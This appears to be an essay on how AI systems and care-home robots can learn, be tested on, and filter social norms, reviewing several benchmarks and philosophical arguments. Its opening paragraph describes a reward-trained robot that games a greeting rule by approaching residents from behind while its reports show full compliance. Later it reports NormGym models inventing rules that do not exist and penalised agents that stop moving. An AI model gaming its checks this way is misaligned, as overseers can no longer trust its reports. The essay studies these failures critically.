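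A machine that learns by reward and loses points for breaking a rule may learn to bring about an exception to the rule instead of complying with it. Alcaraz calls this risk norm avoidance. Suppose engineers penalise a robot for passing a resident without a greeting, unless the resident is facing away. If greetings slow it down, the robot may learn to approach people from behind, and every report will still show full compliance. Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting can prevent this, because programmers have overlooked flaws in their specifications many times.

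### Written rules and unwritten norms together: HAVA

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these methods. Its system has a set of written rules for law and safety. If the machine picks an action that would break one, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The system also has a set of norms learned from records of how people behave. The machine can break these, but it is penalized for doing so.

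The price is the machine's reputation, a number w between 0 and 1. Whenever the machine earns a reward r for its task, it receives only

- w × r, if r is positive;
- (2 − w) × r, if r is negative.

A machine with a perfect reputation gets the full reward, while one with a reputation of 0 gets nothing for success and twice the penalty for failure. Reputation falls immediately when the machine breaks a norm and recovers slowly while it follows the norms, at a rate the designers choose.

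In a small example, the faster a machine's lost reputation recovered, the more offensive its best-scoring route was. The machine had to reach a goal worth 100 points, and the shortest route crossed a lawn that people avoid. When reputation recovered in four steps, the most offensive route scored best, with 86 points against 67 for the route around the lawn. When recovery took five to eight steps, a less offensive route across the lawn scored best. Once recovery took nine steps, only going around was worthwhile.

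Varys and colleagues then trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction. The written rules covered the speed limit and right of way, and the learned norms covered how sharply drivers accelerate and brake. The drivers in the data took between 217 and 225 time steps to get through. A car trained with only the written rules took about 150, because it accelerated aggressively to avoid waiting. A car trained with only the learned norms accelerated gently but drove through without giving way, and took about 160. A car trained with both, and with slow forgiveness, took 225, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its driving and the drivers'.

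These drivers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the car drives like a person. The car with only learned norms was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules for it. Its dangerous crossing shows that the learned norms either lacked the rule about giving way or gave it too little weight. The result for the car with only written rules is more instructive, because that car obeyed every law it had been given and was still dangerous to drive behind.

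For the care home, separating unbreakable rules from those that carry a penalty when broken is sensible, but the learned half has two drawbacks. The system treats anything that people in the data do as acceptable unless a written rule forbids it, so it would copy staff who talk to each other as if residents weren't there. The learned norms are also stored in a neural network, and because a resident can't read them there and the manager can't correct one without retraining, norms that residents may want to dispute are better written down.

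### What developers write about norms

Developers' guidelines are mostly less specific than this. Microsoft's guideline *Match relevant social norms* advises designers of AI products to deliver a service in the way users would expect, given their social and cultural context. For example, an informal tone may seem friendly in the United States but impolite in more formal cultures. This is good advice for a designer, who can find out what users expect, but a machine would need much more detail.

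Anthropic and OpenAI write longer documents that they also use in training. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Anthropic sets the outer limits, organisations that deploy Claude can adjust its default behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further as far as the organisation allows. Anthropic treats these adjustments as information about the situation, which changes the best thing to do but not the underlying standards. It also asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept and to avoid reducing the differences between those traditions.

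In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI uses a stricter hierarchy, in which each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override the top level, while the lowest contains defaults that even hints in the context can override. OpenAI asks its models not to assume that a user shares a particular country's outlook, and to adapt when a user specifies a cultural framework.

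Under either document, a care home could tell its robot to use surnames, and a resident could tell it to call her Anna. The developers have decided who may supply a local rule and what limits apply to it. Neither document contains the home's own norms, so the home still has to write them as rules.

### The greeting rule, from evidence to text

Suppose the builders return to the home with 100 residents and collect the following evidence. As before, the figures are invented.

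- They watch the corridor for two weeks. Staff greet a resident in 180 of 200 first meetings of the day, but in only 30 of 150 later ones.
- They ask residents whether the robot should greet them when it first meets them each day. 82 say yes, 11 say no and 7 have no opinion, which gives an interval of [0.82, 0.89].
- They ask whether it should greet them again later. 15 say yes, 75 say no and 10 have no opinion, which gives [0.15, 0.25].
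- Most residents call a robot that passes them in silence "a bit rude", and one that wakes them up "very inappropriate".
- The chaplain mentions that several residents pray by the lounge window before breakfast. No engineer had recognised this as prayer.

Residents clearly favor a first greeting and are equally clear that one is enough. The majority doesn't have to overrule the 11 who object, because the robot can leave each of them alone.

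| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | First meeting of the day with a resident, in the corridor or lounge, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. |
| Whom it binds | The robot. Staff keep their own custom |
| Act | Obligatory: a spoken greeting |
| Exceptions | The resident is asleep, praying, on the telephone or in conversation, or has asked the robot not to greet her. Somebody needs help |
| Strength | Moderate. It gives way to any care task |
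| Evidence and date | Observation, survey and chaplain's interview, October 2026. Repeat in April 2027 |
| Who may change it | Each resident for herself, and the residents' committee for everyone |

In the conditional form, this is O(greet | first meeting, daytime, shared room), with the exceptions as default rules. For a robot that runs on a language model, the builders also write it out:

> Greet each resident the first time each day that you meet her in the corridor or lounge between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. Slow down, face her, say "good morning", "good afternoon" or "good evening" with her surname or the name she has chosen, and give her time to answer. Don't offer your hand. If she is asleep, praying, on the telephone or talking to someone, say nothing and greet her the next time you meet. If she has asked you not to greet her, don't. If somebody needs help, help first. Residents take a greeting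 as a sign that they have been noticed, so if a resident can't hear you, show her in some other way that you have noticed her.

The text treats the exceptions differently. The robot still has to greet the resident who was asleep, but not the one who asked it to stop. Its last two sentences give the reason, so that the robot can greet a deaf resident even though the builders didn't write a rule about waving.

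### Two ways to get it wrong

A hurried engineer might have written "greet residents when you see them". If the robot crosses the lounge fifteen times a day and twenty residents are sitting there, it will produce 300 greetings. The finished rule limits greetings to "the first meeting of the day", so the robot produces at most twenty. Under the short version, the robot would also wake people up, interrupt prayers and say good morning to a woman whose husband is being carried out on a stretcher. Most of these mistakes occur because the rule leaves out the norm's context, so restoring it would fix many of them at once, without the engineer having to add an exception after each complaint.

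The other failure is harder to detect. Suppose the engineers save time by keeping only the measurable part of the text, a greeting with the correct name at the first meeting of the day. The robot now says "good morning, Mrs Novak" as it passes her at full speed. She answers, but it has already turned the corner, and she feels more ignored than if it had said nothing. The log records that it greeted every resident on time.

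It would help if the builders specified that the words count as a greeting only when the robot has slowed down, is facing the resident and waits for a reply. An engineer can measure all three. But a robot could do them all and Mrs Novak might still feel that nobody had noticed her, so the builders would have to ask her.

The greeting can also lose its meaning even when the robot does everything right. If the robot greets everyone reliably, busy staff may start to leave the greeting to it. Mrs Novak would then hear "good morning" every day, possibly without any person having looked at her. No change to the robot's rule can prevent this, so the home has to make sure staff keep greeting her themselves.

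## Testing whether a machine knows and can learn norms

Before a greeting robot starts work, its builders have to check that it greets residents as the rule requires. They also have to check how it behaves when they have written no rule for the situation, which is most of the time. The robot must then either already know the local norm or learn it from the people in the room.

A language model picks up many norms from its training text. That text probably mentions thousands of times that people take off their shoes in a Japanese home, so the model can advise a visitor to do the same. But the text can't cover where the snack queue starts in one particular lounge, so the model would have to learn that norm after training. Researchers test knowledge of norms by comparing a model's answers with what people in a country say they do or value. To test learning, they have to make up a norm, because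 a model that follows a familiar one may only be recalling it from training.

### Familiar norms in open conversation

Many tests of cultural knowledge use true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. But a model that picks the right answer about Egyptian table manners may still give a traveller bad advice when she asks how to thank her host. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models in open-ended conversations. It first sorts norms along six dimensions, so that it can check each reply only against the norms that apply. The examples in the table are from the care home.

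| Dimension | What it records | The greeting norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society or smaller group that has the norm | This care home |
| Situational context | Whether the norm holds generally or only in some situations | Only at the first meeting of the day |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI system, or both | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Language |
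| Mode of articulation | Whether the wording commands or describes | "Greet residents" commands, "staff greet residents" describes |
| Basis of adherence | Formal pressure, such as a law, or informal pressure | Informal |

The interactional context matters most for the test. A chatbot can break a norm between people only through its advice. According to NormAd, the collection of norms that Cheng and colleagues used, a guest in Egypt leaves a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host's hospitality. A chatbot that tells the guest to finish everything leads her to break this norm. But a chatbot can break a norm of conversation directly, for instance by asking a Canadian user, unprompted, about his wealth or politics.

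The researchers wrote prompts for five kinds of scenario: the user challenged a norm, the user asked for help that required knowing a norm she hadn't mentioned, the chatbot was tempted to break a norm of conversation, the chatbot had to uphold one, or the norm was irrelevant. They combined these with four things a user might want, such as a recommendation or an explanation, and wrote each prompt with and without the country's name, which gave 40 prompts for each norm. One language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply violated them. Advice counted as a violation if it encouraged or justified breaking a norm.

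| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms of conversation, country not named | Norms of conversation, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country clearly lowered only one of these rates, Gemini's rate for norms between people. This suggests that not knowing which country the user meant wasn't the only reason the models failed. All three models violated the norms of Western countries such as the United States and Sweden less often than those of Eastern countries such as China and South Korea.

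The percentages don't show how often chatbots offend people in ordinary use, because many of the prompts were designed to invite a violation. The researchers collected one reply to each prompt, in May and June 2025, from models that are now several generations old. No human expert checked the judging models. A model that is poor at judging Korean manners will miss some violations and may flag replies that contain none, so the difference between Western and Eastern countries could be larger or smaller than it looks.

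The results also depend on NormAd's norms being accurate. One of them is that guests in Sudan should arrive no more than ten minutes late. A model that advised guests they could arrive later would lose marks even if many Sudanese hosts agreed with the advice.

### Moral priorities in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, compares models with more than 90,000 people in 48 countries who answered a questionnaire about moral values. The questionnaire covers six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. One purity statement compares the human body to a temple.

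In an article for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the researchers say that in 2024 they asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to answer the same questionnaire the way an average citizen of each country would. The models consistently gave too much weight to care and too little to purity. They also overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated it for several other countries, including Morocco and Nigeria. In a conference abstract about the study, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) single out the Middle East as a region whose values the models stereotyped.

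People make a similar mistake about each other. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, psychologists use the term "valence inaccuracy" for overestimating the good traits of people like oneself and underestimating the same traits in outsiders. A language model belongs to no group, so its mistake needs another explanation. The researchers think a plausible cause is the training text, much of which is in English and from Western countries, but they haven't tested this directly.

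An error of this kind could affect a care robot. Suppose a Muslim resident refuses a meal because the cook used a pan that had held pork. A robot that underestimates how much purity matters to her may assure her that the kitchen washed the pan, as if she were worried about germs. Even with a perfect estimate of her country's values, the robot wouldn't know what she expects of the kitchen. The questionnaire also asked people for their own views, so it doesn't measure what they do or what they think others expect.

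The researchers say they don't know whether newer models make the same errors. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tests a wider range of models, 20 in all, against two surveys, one covering 19 moral topics in 55 countries and the other 8 topics in 39 countries. It obtains each model's judgement both by asking for a rating and by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers before it gives one. The two results can disagree, because a model trained to be tactful may avoid a rating that would otherwise have been its most likely answer. A researcher who used only one method might therefore report a difference between countries that is partly due to the method.

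### Differences between languages

Anthropic reported in a 2026 study that Claude behaves differently in different languages, but cautioned that this may be either a flaw or an adaptation. Suppose a robot is more formal in Polish than in English. This is polite if Polish-speaking residents prefer formality. But if the robot also leaves out half of the warnings about their medication in Polish, that is a flaw, whatever they prefer. A list of the differences doesn't show which are flaws, so builders who want a model to adapt to a culture have to compare its answers in a language with what people who speak it want.

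Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model moral and civic questions in several languages and compared its answers with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied meaningfully with the language, but this variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Much of the variation therefore doesn't seem to have been adaptation, and the result suggests that the Western bias of the 2024 models isn't unique to them.

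Language is an imprecise guide to culture. People speak Arabic from Morocco to Iraq, and a resident who speaks Turkish may have lived in Berlin for fifty years. If a robot switched to manners typical of Ankara when she spoke Turkish, it could still misjudge what she expects.

### Learning a hidden norm: NormGym

No survey contains the norms of a single lounge, so a robot must be able to learn them. NormGym, a set of simulated communities by Li and colleagues, measures this part of normative competence. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid that represents a place such as a café, a library or a hospital. The six to ten agents there each belong to one of three groups, shown by shirt colour. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. When an agent breaks the local norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears next to it for one step. If the newcomer breaks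 the norm, it also loses 20 points, twice what it gains for reaching a goal.

The 50 norms are all silly rules, so a model can't work them out from general principles or its training data. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and, after each step, writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. The researchers then keep the newcomer's final guess unchanged and give it three new tasks in the café and three in a different place, each designed so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

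A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations. Reaching the goals is required because an agent that never moves breaks hardly any rules. Li and colleagues also trained simpler programs, which had no language model and learned only from rewards, for a million steps on each norm. When penalized for violations, these programs waited on more than half of their steps in the café, and in about a fifth of the tests they never moved. Without penalties, they reached nearly every goal but rarely obeyed the norm.

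The table shows joint success in the café for three language models, and for one of them when the researchers told it the norm.

| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100.0% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
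| Coordination (16) | The queue zigzags away from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation (11) | Each group has its own seating area | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All (50) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

The last column separates learning a norm from obeying it. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same kinds of tasks with and without the norm stated, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The difference was largest for queues. When told the shape of the queue, it nearly always joined correctly, but it rarely recognised the shape by watching. Li and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 5 with the norm stated, so it's unknown how many of its failures came from not learning the norm and how many from not obeying it.

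The four smaller models had almost no joint successes. This is little evidence about their ability to learn norms, because they often failed to reach their goals. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, reached 3% of them. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7%, so most of its failures come from breaking norms.

The two best models did nearly as well in places they hadn't seen before, with 51.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 40.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they had mostly learned about the norm rather than the café. But each model had only one learning period per norm, and all six tests of that norm relied on the same final guess. One lucky or unlucky guess could therefore change several results, so the ranking of the models within a family isn't very reliable.

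### The human score

People achieved 88.0%, but this figure isn't the average person's score. Li and colleagues recruited 50 participants, who each tried two norms out of a random selection of 25, and reported only the best performance for each norm. On average, four people tried each one. If every participant had a 41% chance of mastering any norm, the best of four would still succeed on about 88% of them, since

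1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88

The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, which had only one try at each norm. The figure confirms that people can learn most of these norms, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't show how far the models are behind people.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models differed from people more clearly in the evidence they used. A judging model compared the newcomer's guess with the true norm at every step. Guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents moved within that distance 173 times without a penalty, but the model changed its guess only after it received a penalty itself. Most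 human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

This is probably the most worrying result for a care home. If a robot learns a norm only by breaking it, it has to offend somebody for each norm it learns. The newcomer in the simulation loses some points for a violation, but a violation in the lounge also bothers the resident whose conversation the robot interrupted.

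The models also learned rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues broke the final guesses down into separate rules and found that 43% of those from Claude Opus 5 had no basis in the true norm. When the norm was that the queue bends to the left, the model described the queue correctly but added that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. A false rule lowers the score only if it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals. In a care home, a robot that had learned a false rule against passing the aquarium would take a longer route every day, and its builders might never find out why.

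Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others from the same family. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy on those judgments from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success remained at zero. Training it both to judge and to act raised joint success to 13.7%. Even then, it hardly used other agents' behaviour to revise its guesses. A larger model might benefit more, but they didn't train one.

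### Earning a place in the discussion: Reading the Room

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues made the reward for learning a norm more like what people get from joining a group. Two copies of GPT-5-nano discuss 50 difficult exam questions, and a weaker model, Gemma-3 4B, joins them as a newcomer. If its message follows their norm, they share their answers and reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over time.

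The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms. Some were about wording or symbols, such as including a smiley or opening with "Great question!" Others required invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "drendal" in place of "and".

A record of past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn these norms. It could see its last ten discussions, including messages in which the others had followed the norm, but it rarely followed the norm itself and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. It did little better with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. But the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others wouldn't engage. A person might also try stronger arguments or a friendlier tone before thinking to add a smiley, so the result may reflect a failure to suspect a norm as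 much as a failure to learn one.

Wynn and colleagues then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

- The editor makes the message consistent with patterns in earlier conversations, without describing a rule.
- The editor first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- The editor contrasts messages that follow the norm with the newcomer's rejected ones.
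- The editor tries to infer what each of the other agents believes about the norm.

All four designs helped, and the first was the most successful overall, with messages following the norm about 61% of the time. But the results varied greatly between norms that seem equally hard. With Qwen3 8B as the editor in the first design, messages followed the norm of beginning with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the norm of beginning with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Across all designs and editors, norms that only required adding a symbol or a phrase were the easiest. Norms that required using a word an exact number of times were among the hardest, probably because the editor had to keep count through the whole message. Some failures may therefore come from poor counting rather than a failure to learn the norm, and Wynn and colleagues have no equivalent of NormGym's told condition to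 distinguish the two.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave the other agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning symbol, while one agent also added stars and another kept using the word "side". The other agents did not object if an editor new to the group left these habits out. The editors copied them anyway, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. Many showed the habits more often than they followed the norm. One editor concluded that every response had to contain the lightning symbol, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

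Children also copy pointless actions, but according to studies Wynn and colleagues cite, they copy fewer when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether the models would do the same, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as beginning every answer with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and its editor were told about the limit. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, correct answers and compliance with the norm each fell by more than half. The editors kept the long habits, which left too little room to answer the question or follow the norm.

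Copying everything has another disadvantage, which the experiment doesn't measure separately. A newcomer that includes the star along with the lightning symbol gets an answer, so it has no reason to drop the star. To learn that the star is unnecessary, it would have to leave it out and see whether the others still replied. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out whether the others would have objected if one feature of the message had been missing.

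Li and colleagues also tested for copying and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade using a particular door. In one of them, it interpreted the pauses as agents queuing or giving way to each other.

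The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Li and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that has to learn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma-3 4B, with an editor such as Gemma 4 31B |
| What its instructions say | A norm may apply, and a red cross marks a violation | The newcomer's don't mention a norm, and the editor's vary with the design |
| Sign of disapproval | A red cross on the agent that broke the norm | "No response." |
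| Irrelevant habits | One, which all the other agents share | Several, which belong to individual agents |
| What counts as a failure | A violation or an unreached goal | Copying any of the habits |

The instructions probably account for some of the difference. In Wynn and colleagues' first design, the researchers asked the editor to match the patterns in earlier conversations, so an editor that added a star was following instructions. But they told the contrasting editor to find the simplest rule that separated accepted from rejected messages, and it still copied habits, though less often. In the fourth design, the editor saw the other agents' messages without the agents' names, which would have made it hard to tell a norm that both agents followed from a habit of only one.

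The last row of the table matters at least as much. Li and colleagues' newcomer could have paused after every move and still gotten a perfect score, because pausing broke no rule. Their result shows that the habit seldom prevented the model from learning the norm, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted how often the habit was copied. Li and colleagues also chose norms the model had already mastered, which are probably the easiest for it. So the papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A stronger model that knows it is looking for a norm can usually find one among irrelevant habits, but neither paper shows that it would stop adding rules of its own. The unfounded rules in Claude Opus 5's guesses suggest that a stronger model might still add them.

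### From simulated communities to the lounge

The norms stay the same throughout both experiments, but a care home's norms can change when a few residents leave or a new manager arrives. The stronger models in NormGym did most of their learning in the first 50 steps and changed their guesses little after that, although they continued to break norms. If the norm had changed at step 100, they might have kept to the old one for a long time, but nobody has tested this.

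The simulated agents also react immediately and never make a mistake. In the lounge, a resident may instead say nothing to the robot and complain to her daughter on Sunday. She may excuse the robot because it is new, or snap at it because her hip hurts. The signal "No response." is closer than a red cross to how people respond to each other, but the agents in that experiment still send it after every violation and never for any other reason. A robot that learned well from such perfect signals could learn many false rules from people.

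The tests also leave out norms that mean something to the agents who follow them. The invented norms are deliberately meaningless, because a meaning would give the model a way to guess. A newcomer that learned to zigzag in a queue has learned what the others enforce, which is enough for many social norms. But a high score in NormGym wouldn't show that a robot could avoid advising the man in the skullcap to uncover his head at dinner.

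Builders can use some of the researchers' methods in the home. Suppose staff act out 50 encounters with the robot, including some in which the person is asleep, praying or on the telephone. The robot goes through them once with the written greeting rule and once without it, after only watching the corridor for two weeks. If it handles 46 correctly with the rule and 20 without it, the four failures with the rule point to a problem with its sensors or the rule's wording. The much lower score without the rule means the builders should keep writing down the norms that matter instead of relying on the robot to learn them by watching. They could also have every member of staff pause by the aquarium before saying good morning, and see whether the robot starts to do it too.

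## Deciding which norms a machine should not follow

If the residents of a care home expect people from one ethnic group to eat last, a robot with a perfect score in NormGym would serve that group last. Its builders need a reason to leave the norm out, and they won't find one in the surveys and observations they used to identify it.

### Whether a group's norm gives anyone a reason to follow it

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. Suppose people in a lounge queue for snacks. It doesn't follow from this alone that a robot ought to queue. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that nobody should push in front of people who are waiting, which is already a claim about what ought to be.

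People easily assume that members of a group should do whatever is common in it, without first deciding whether the norm should be followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which children and adults in the United States and China noticed or heard that a behaviour was common in a group, then thought less of members who behaved differently. A machine trained on human judgements will probably make the same assumption.

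Relativists hold that an act can be right or wrong only by the standards of some group, so no further fact could show that the group is mistaken. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that moral duties come from a tacit agreement among people about how to treat each other. He thought this explained why most people consider it worse to injure someone than to refuse to help them. Both rich and poor gain from a ban on injury, but a strong duty to help would mostly burden the rich, so the two sides settled on a weak one.

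Moral disagreement, even if it never ended, wouldn't give a visitor or a robot's builders a reason to do as the locals do. Critics of the idea of a single true morality often point to how much people disagree, and some disputes might continue even if both sides knew all the facts and reasoned without error, although this is hard to establish. But "follow the norms of wherever you are" is itself a rule about what everyone ought to do. Relativism also makes it hard to understand a resident who says that her own community's seating rule is unjust, because if the community's standards settle the matter, she is wrong. Harman's example raises a further doubt, since an agreement between unequal parties will tend to favour the stronger.

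On a middle position, a norm gives people reasons through what it secures, which can include reliance, respect and fair coordination. For example, a resident who leaves the snack queue to fetch her glasses relies on the others to keep her place. On respect, Laura Valentini argues in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023) that honouring the norms other people are committed to is a way of respecting them as agents, provided the norms are morally permissible. On fair coordination, H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict themselves for a common purpose can fairly expect the same from those who benefit.

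In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to Hart with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. Nozick denied that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window, but never asked for the entertainment, owes them a day of his own. The objection is weaker in the case of a care robot's owners, because they chose to put the machine in a corridor where it can work only because people there already take turns and give way.

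On this view, a norm is no longer binding when it achieves nothing, or when it achieves something by harming people. The snack queue easily passes this test, even though its starting point is arbitrary.

### Moral rules and conventions

Builders would like a quick way to distinguish between norms that protect people and norms that only coordinate them. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test that seemed to do this. An experimenter tells a child about a misdeed, such as one pupil pushing another off a swing, and asks whether it was wrong. She then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at a school in another country, and why. The experimenter classifies the judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere and regardless of authority, and as conventional if the child thinks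 it is wrong only where a rule forbids it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the early results overwhelmingly agreed with Turiel's predictions. Children typically gave the moral pattern of answers for hitting, stealing and breaking other people's belongings, and mentioned the harm. They gave the conventional pattern for chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. Most could make the distinction by their fourth birthday. Earlier psychologists had thought that children of that age treat all rules alike, as bans on whatever adults will punish.

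Later studies made the distinction less clear. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reviews several in which people gave some or all of the moral answers about acts that hurt nobody. Poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it was seriously immoral to clean a toilet with the national flag in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly moral answers about every act they were asked about, including men and women bathing together and a pupil using a teacher's first name. American children thought disgusting table manners were wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities said.

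Kelly and colleagues also noticed that the harmful acts in earlier experiments all came from the schoolyard, even in a study of imprisoned psychopathic murderers. They asked 1,635 adults online about other kinds of harm. In one scenario, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when almost everyone approved, or in 2004. Other scenarios involved slavery and a teacher who spanks a pupil. People's responses did not fit the moral pattern that Turiel's account predicts. The participants were volunteers who found the survey through websites, and the researchers call their grounds for scepticism preliminary.

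In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider Turiel's account effectively rebutted. That is fair for the claim that people everywhere draw the line between moral and conventional rules in the same place. But the later studies don't overturn the finding that small children react differently to hitting and to wearing pyjamas to school.

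The test shows whether somebody holds a judgement as a moral one, not whether the judgement is true, so builders could not use even a perfect version to decide which norms a machine should follow. A man who believes that one ethnic group should eat last in every home, whatever the manager decides, would give two of the answers that mark a moral judgement. The encyclopedia criticizes some researchers for writing as if the test also showed that a judgement is true.

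Turiel's questions are still useful in a survey. Builders can ask residents whether an act would be all right if the manager allowed it, and whether it would be all right in another home. If most say yes to both, the manager can probably change the rule by announcing it. If they say no, a robot that breaks the rule will cause serious offence, and an announcement won't help. Builders have to ask because people can judge the same act differently. In the first-name studies, one group of children saw it as a breach of convention and another saw it as close to a moral wrong.

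### Harmful norms and mistaken ones

Harmful norms can last as long as useful ones. The encyclopedia's entry on normative cognition cites a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which punishment can in theory sustain any norm, including one that harms the people who follow it. So builders can't assume that an old norm is useful.

Suppose staff in the home have always discussed a married woman's treatment with her husband first. A robot that has learned from watching them will take her test results to him. The norm has some benefit, because couples know what to expect and some prefer it. But it keeps news about a woman's own body from her. The home could make things equally predictable by asking each resident who should hear her results. When another rule would provide the same benefit without the harm, builders have no good reason to copy the old one.

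Many of the women may say they don't mind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, including under oppression, so this answer is weaker evidence than it appears. It would be better to offer each woman her results in private for a month and then ask her which arrangement she prefers.

Averaging more opinions doesn't solve the problem either. If most people rating a machine's replies don't notice a kind of discrimination, a machine trained on their ratings will repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people whom the harm affects most, and say that where people disagree strongly, one could even give all the weight to whoever objects most. But the strongest objection in the home might come from a man who refuses to share a table with the group that eats last.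 So builders have to decide what counts as harm before deciding whose objection to weigh more heavily.

For now, a robot should follow norms that people keep up by mistake, like the one among the Saudi husbands, because openly breaking such a norm could embarrass even someone who privately dislikes it. Meanwhile, the home should publish the survey results.

Following a norm and enforcing it are separate decisions. The robot can follow a mistaken norm without correcting anyone who breaks it, and it can wait in the snack queue without reporting people who push in. It should neither follow nor enforce the rule about who eats last.

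### Four ways to filter norms

Human rights are the most familiar limit on the norms a machine should follow. *A/IS culture and context*, the IEEE text, holds that universal human rights must constrain the norms that builders put into a machine, although these rights are too general to design a machine from. It says that where local practices are racist or sexist, the community may have to be persuaded to accept a machine that follows broader humanitarian principles, and that this may require new democratic processes, which it doesn't describe.

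One objection is that such principles are less universal than claimed. No state voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to its articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. Leibo and colleagues argue that designers who try to encode a few neutral principles inevitably bring in assumptions from their own moral tradition. Yet they also defend condemning war crimes, as a principle that some political systems adopted to protect pluralism. The more practical weakness is that human rights don't settle most of a robot's everyday decisions, and they can conflict with each other.

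Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that people with different values negotiate standards for each role a machine plays, such as assistant or driver. In the stricter version, which they favour, builders should be able to justify these standards to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The residents who eat last could reasonably reject the dinner rule. If people can't agree, builders could use the standards those people would have agreed to. Where a machine hardly affects anyone else, each party could also run its own.

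However, anyone who imagines what people would have agreed to is guessing, and residents who disagree about seating will often also disagree about what is reasonable. Some residents with dementia can't negotiate at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the main alternative, adding up everyone's preferences, would require a single scale for comparing all outcomes, and that people can agree on rules far more easily than on such a scale.

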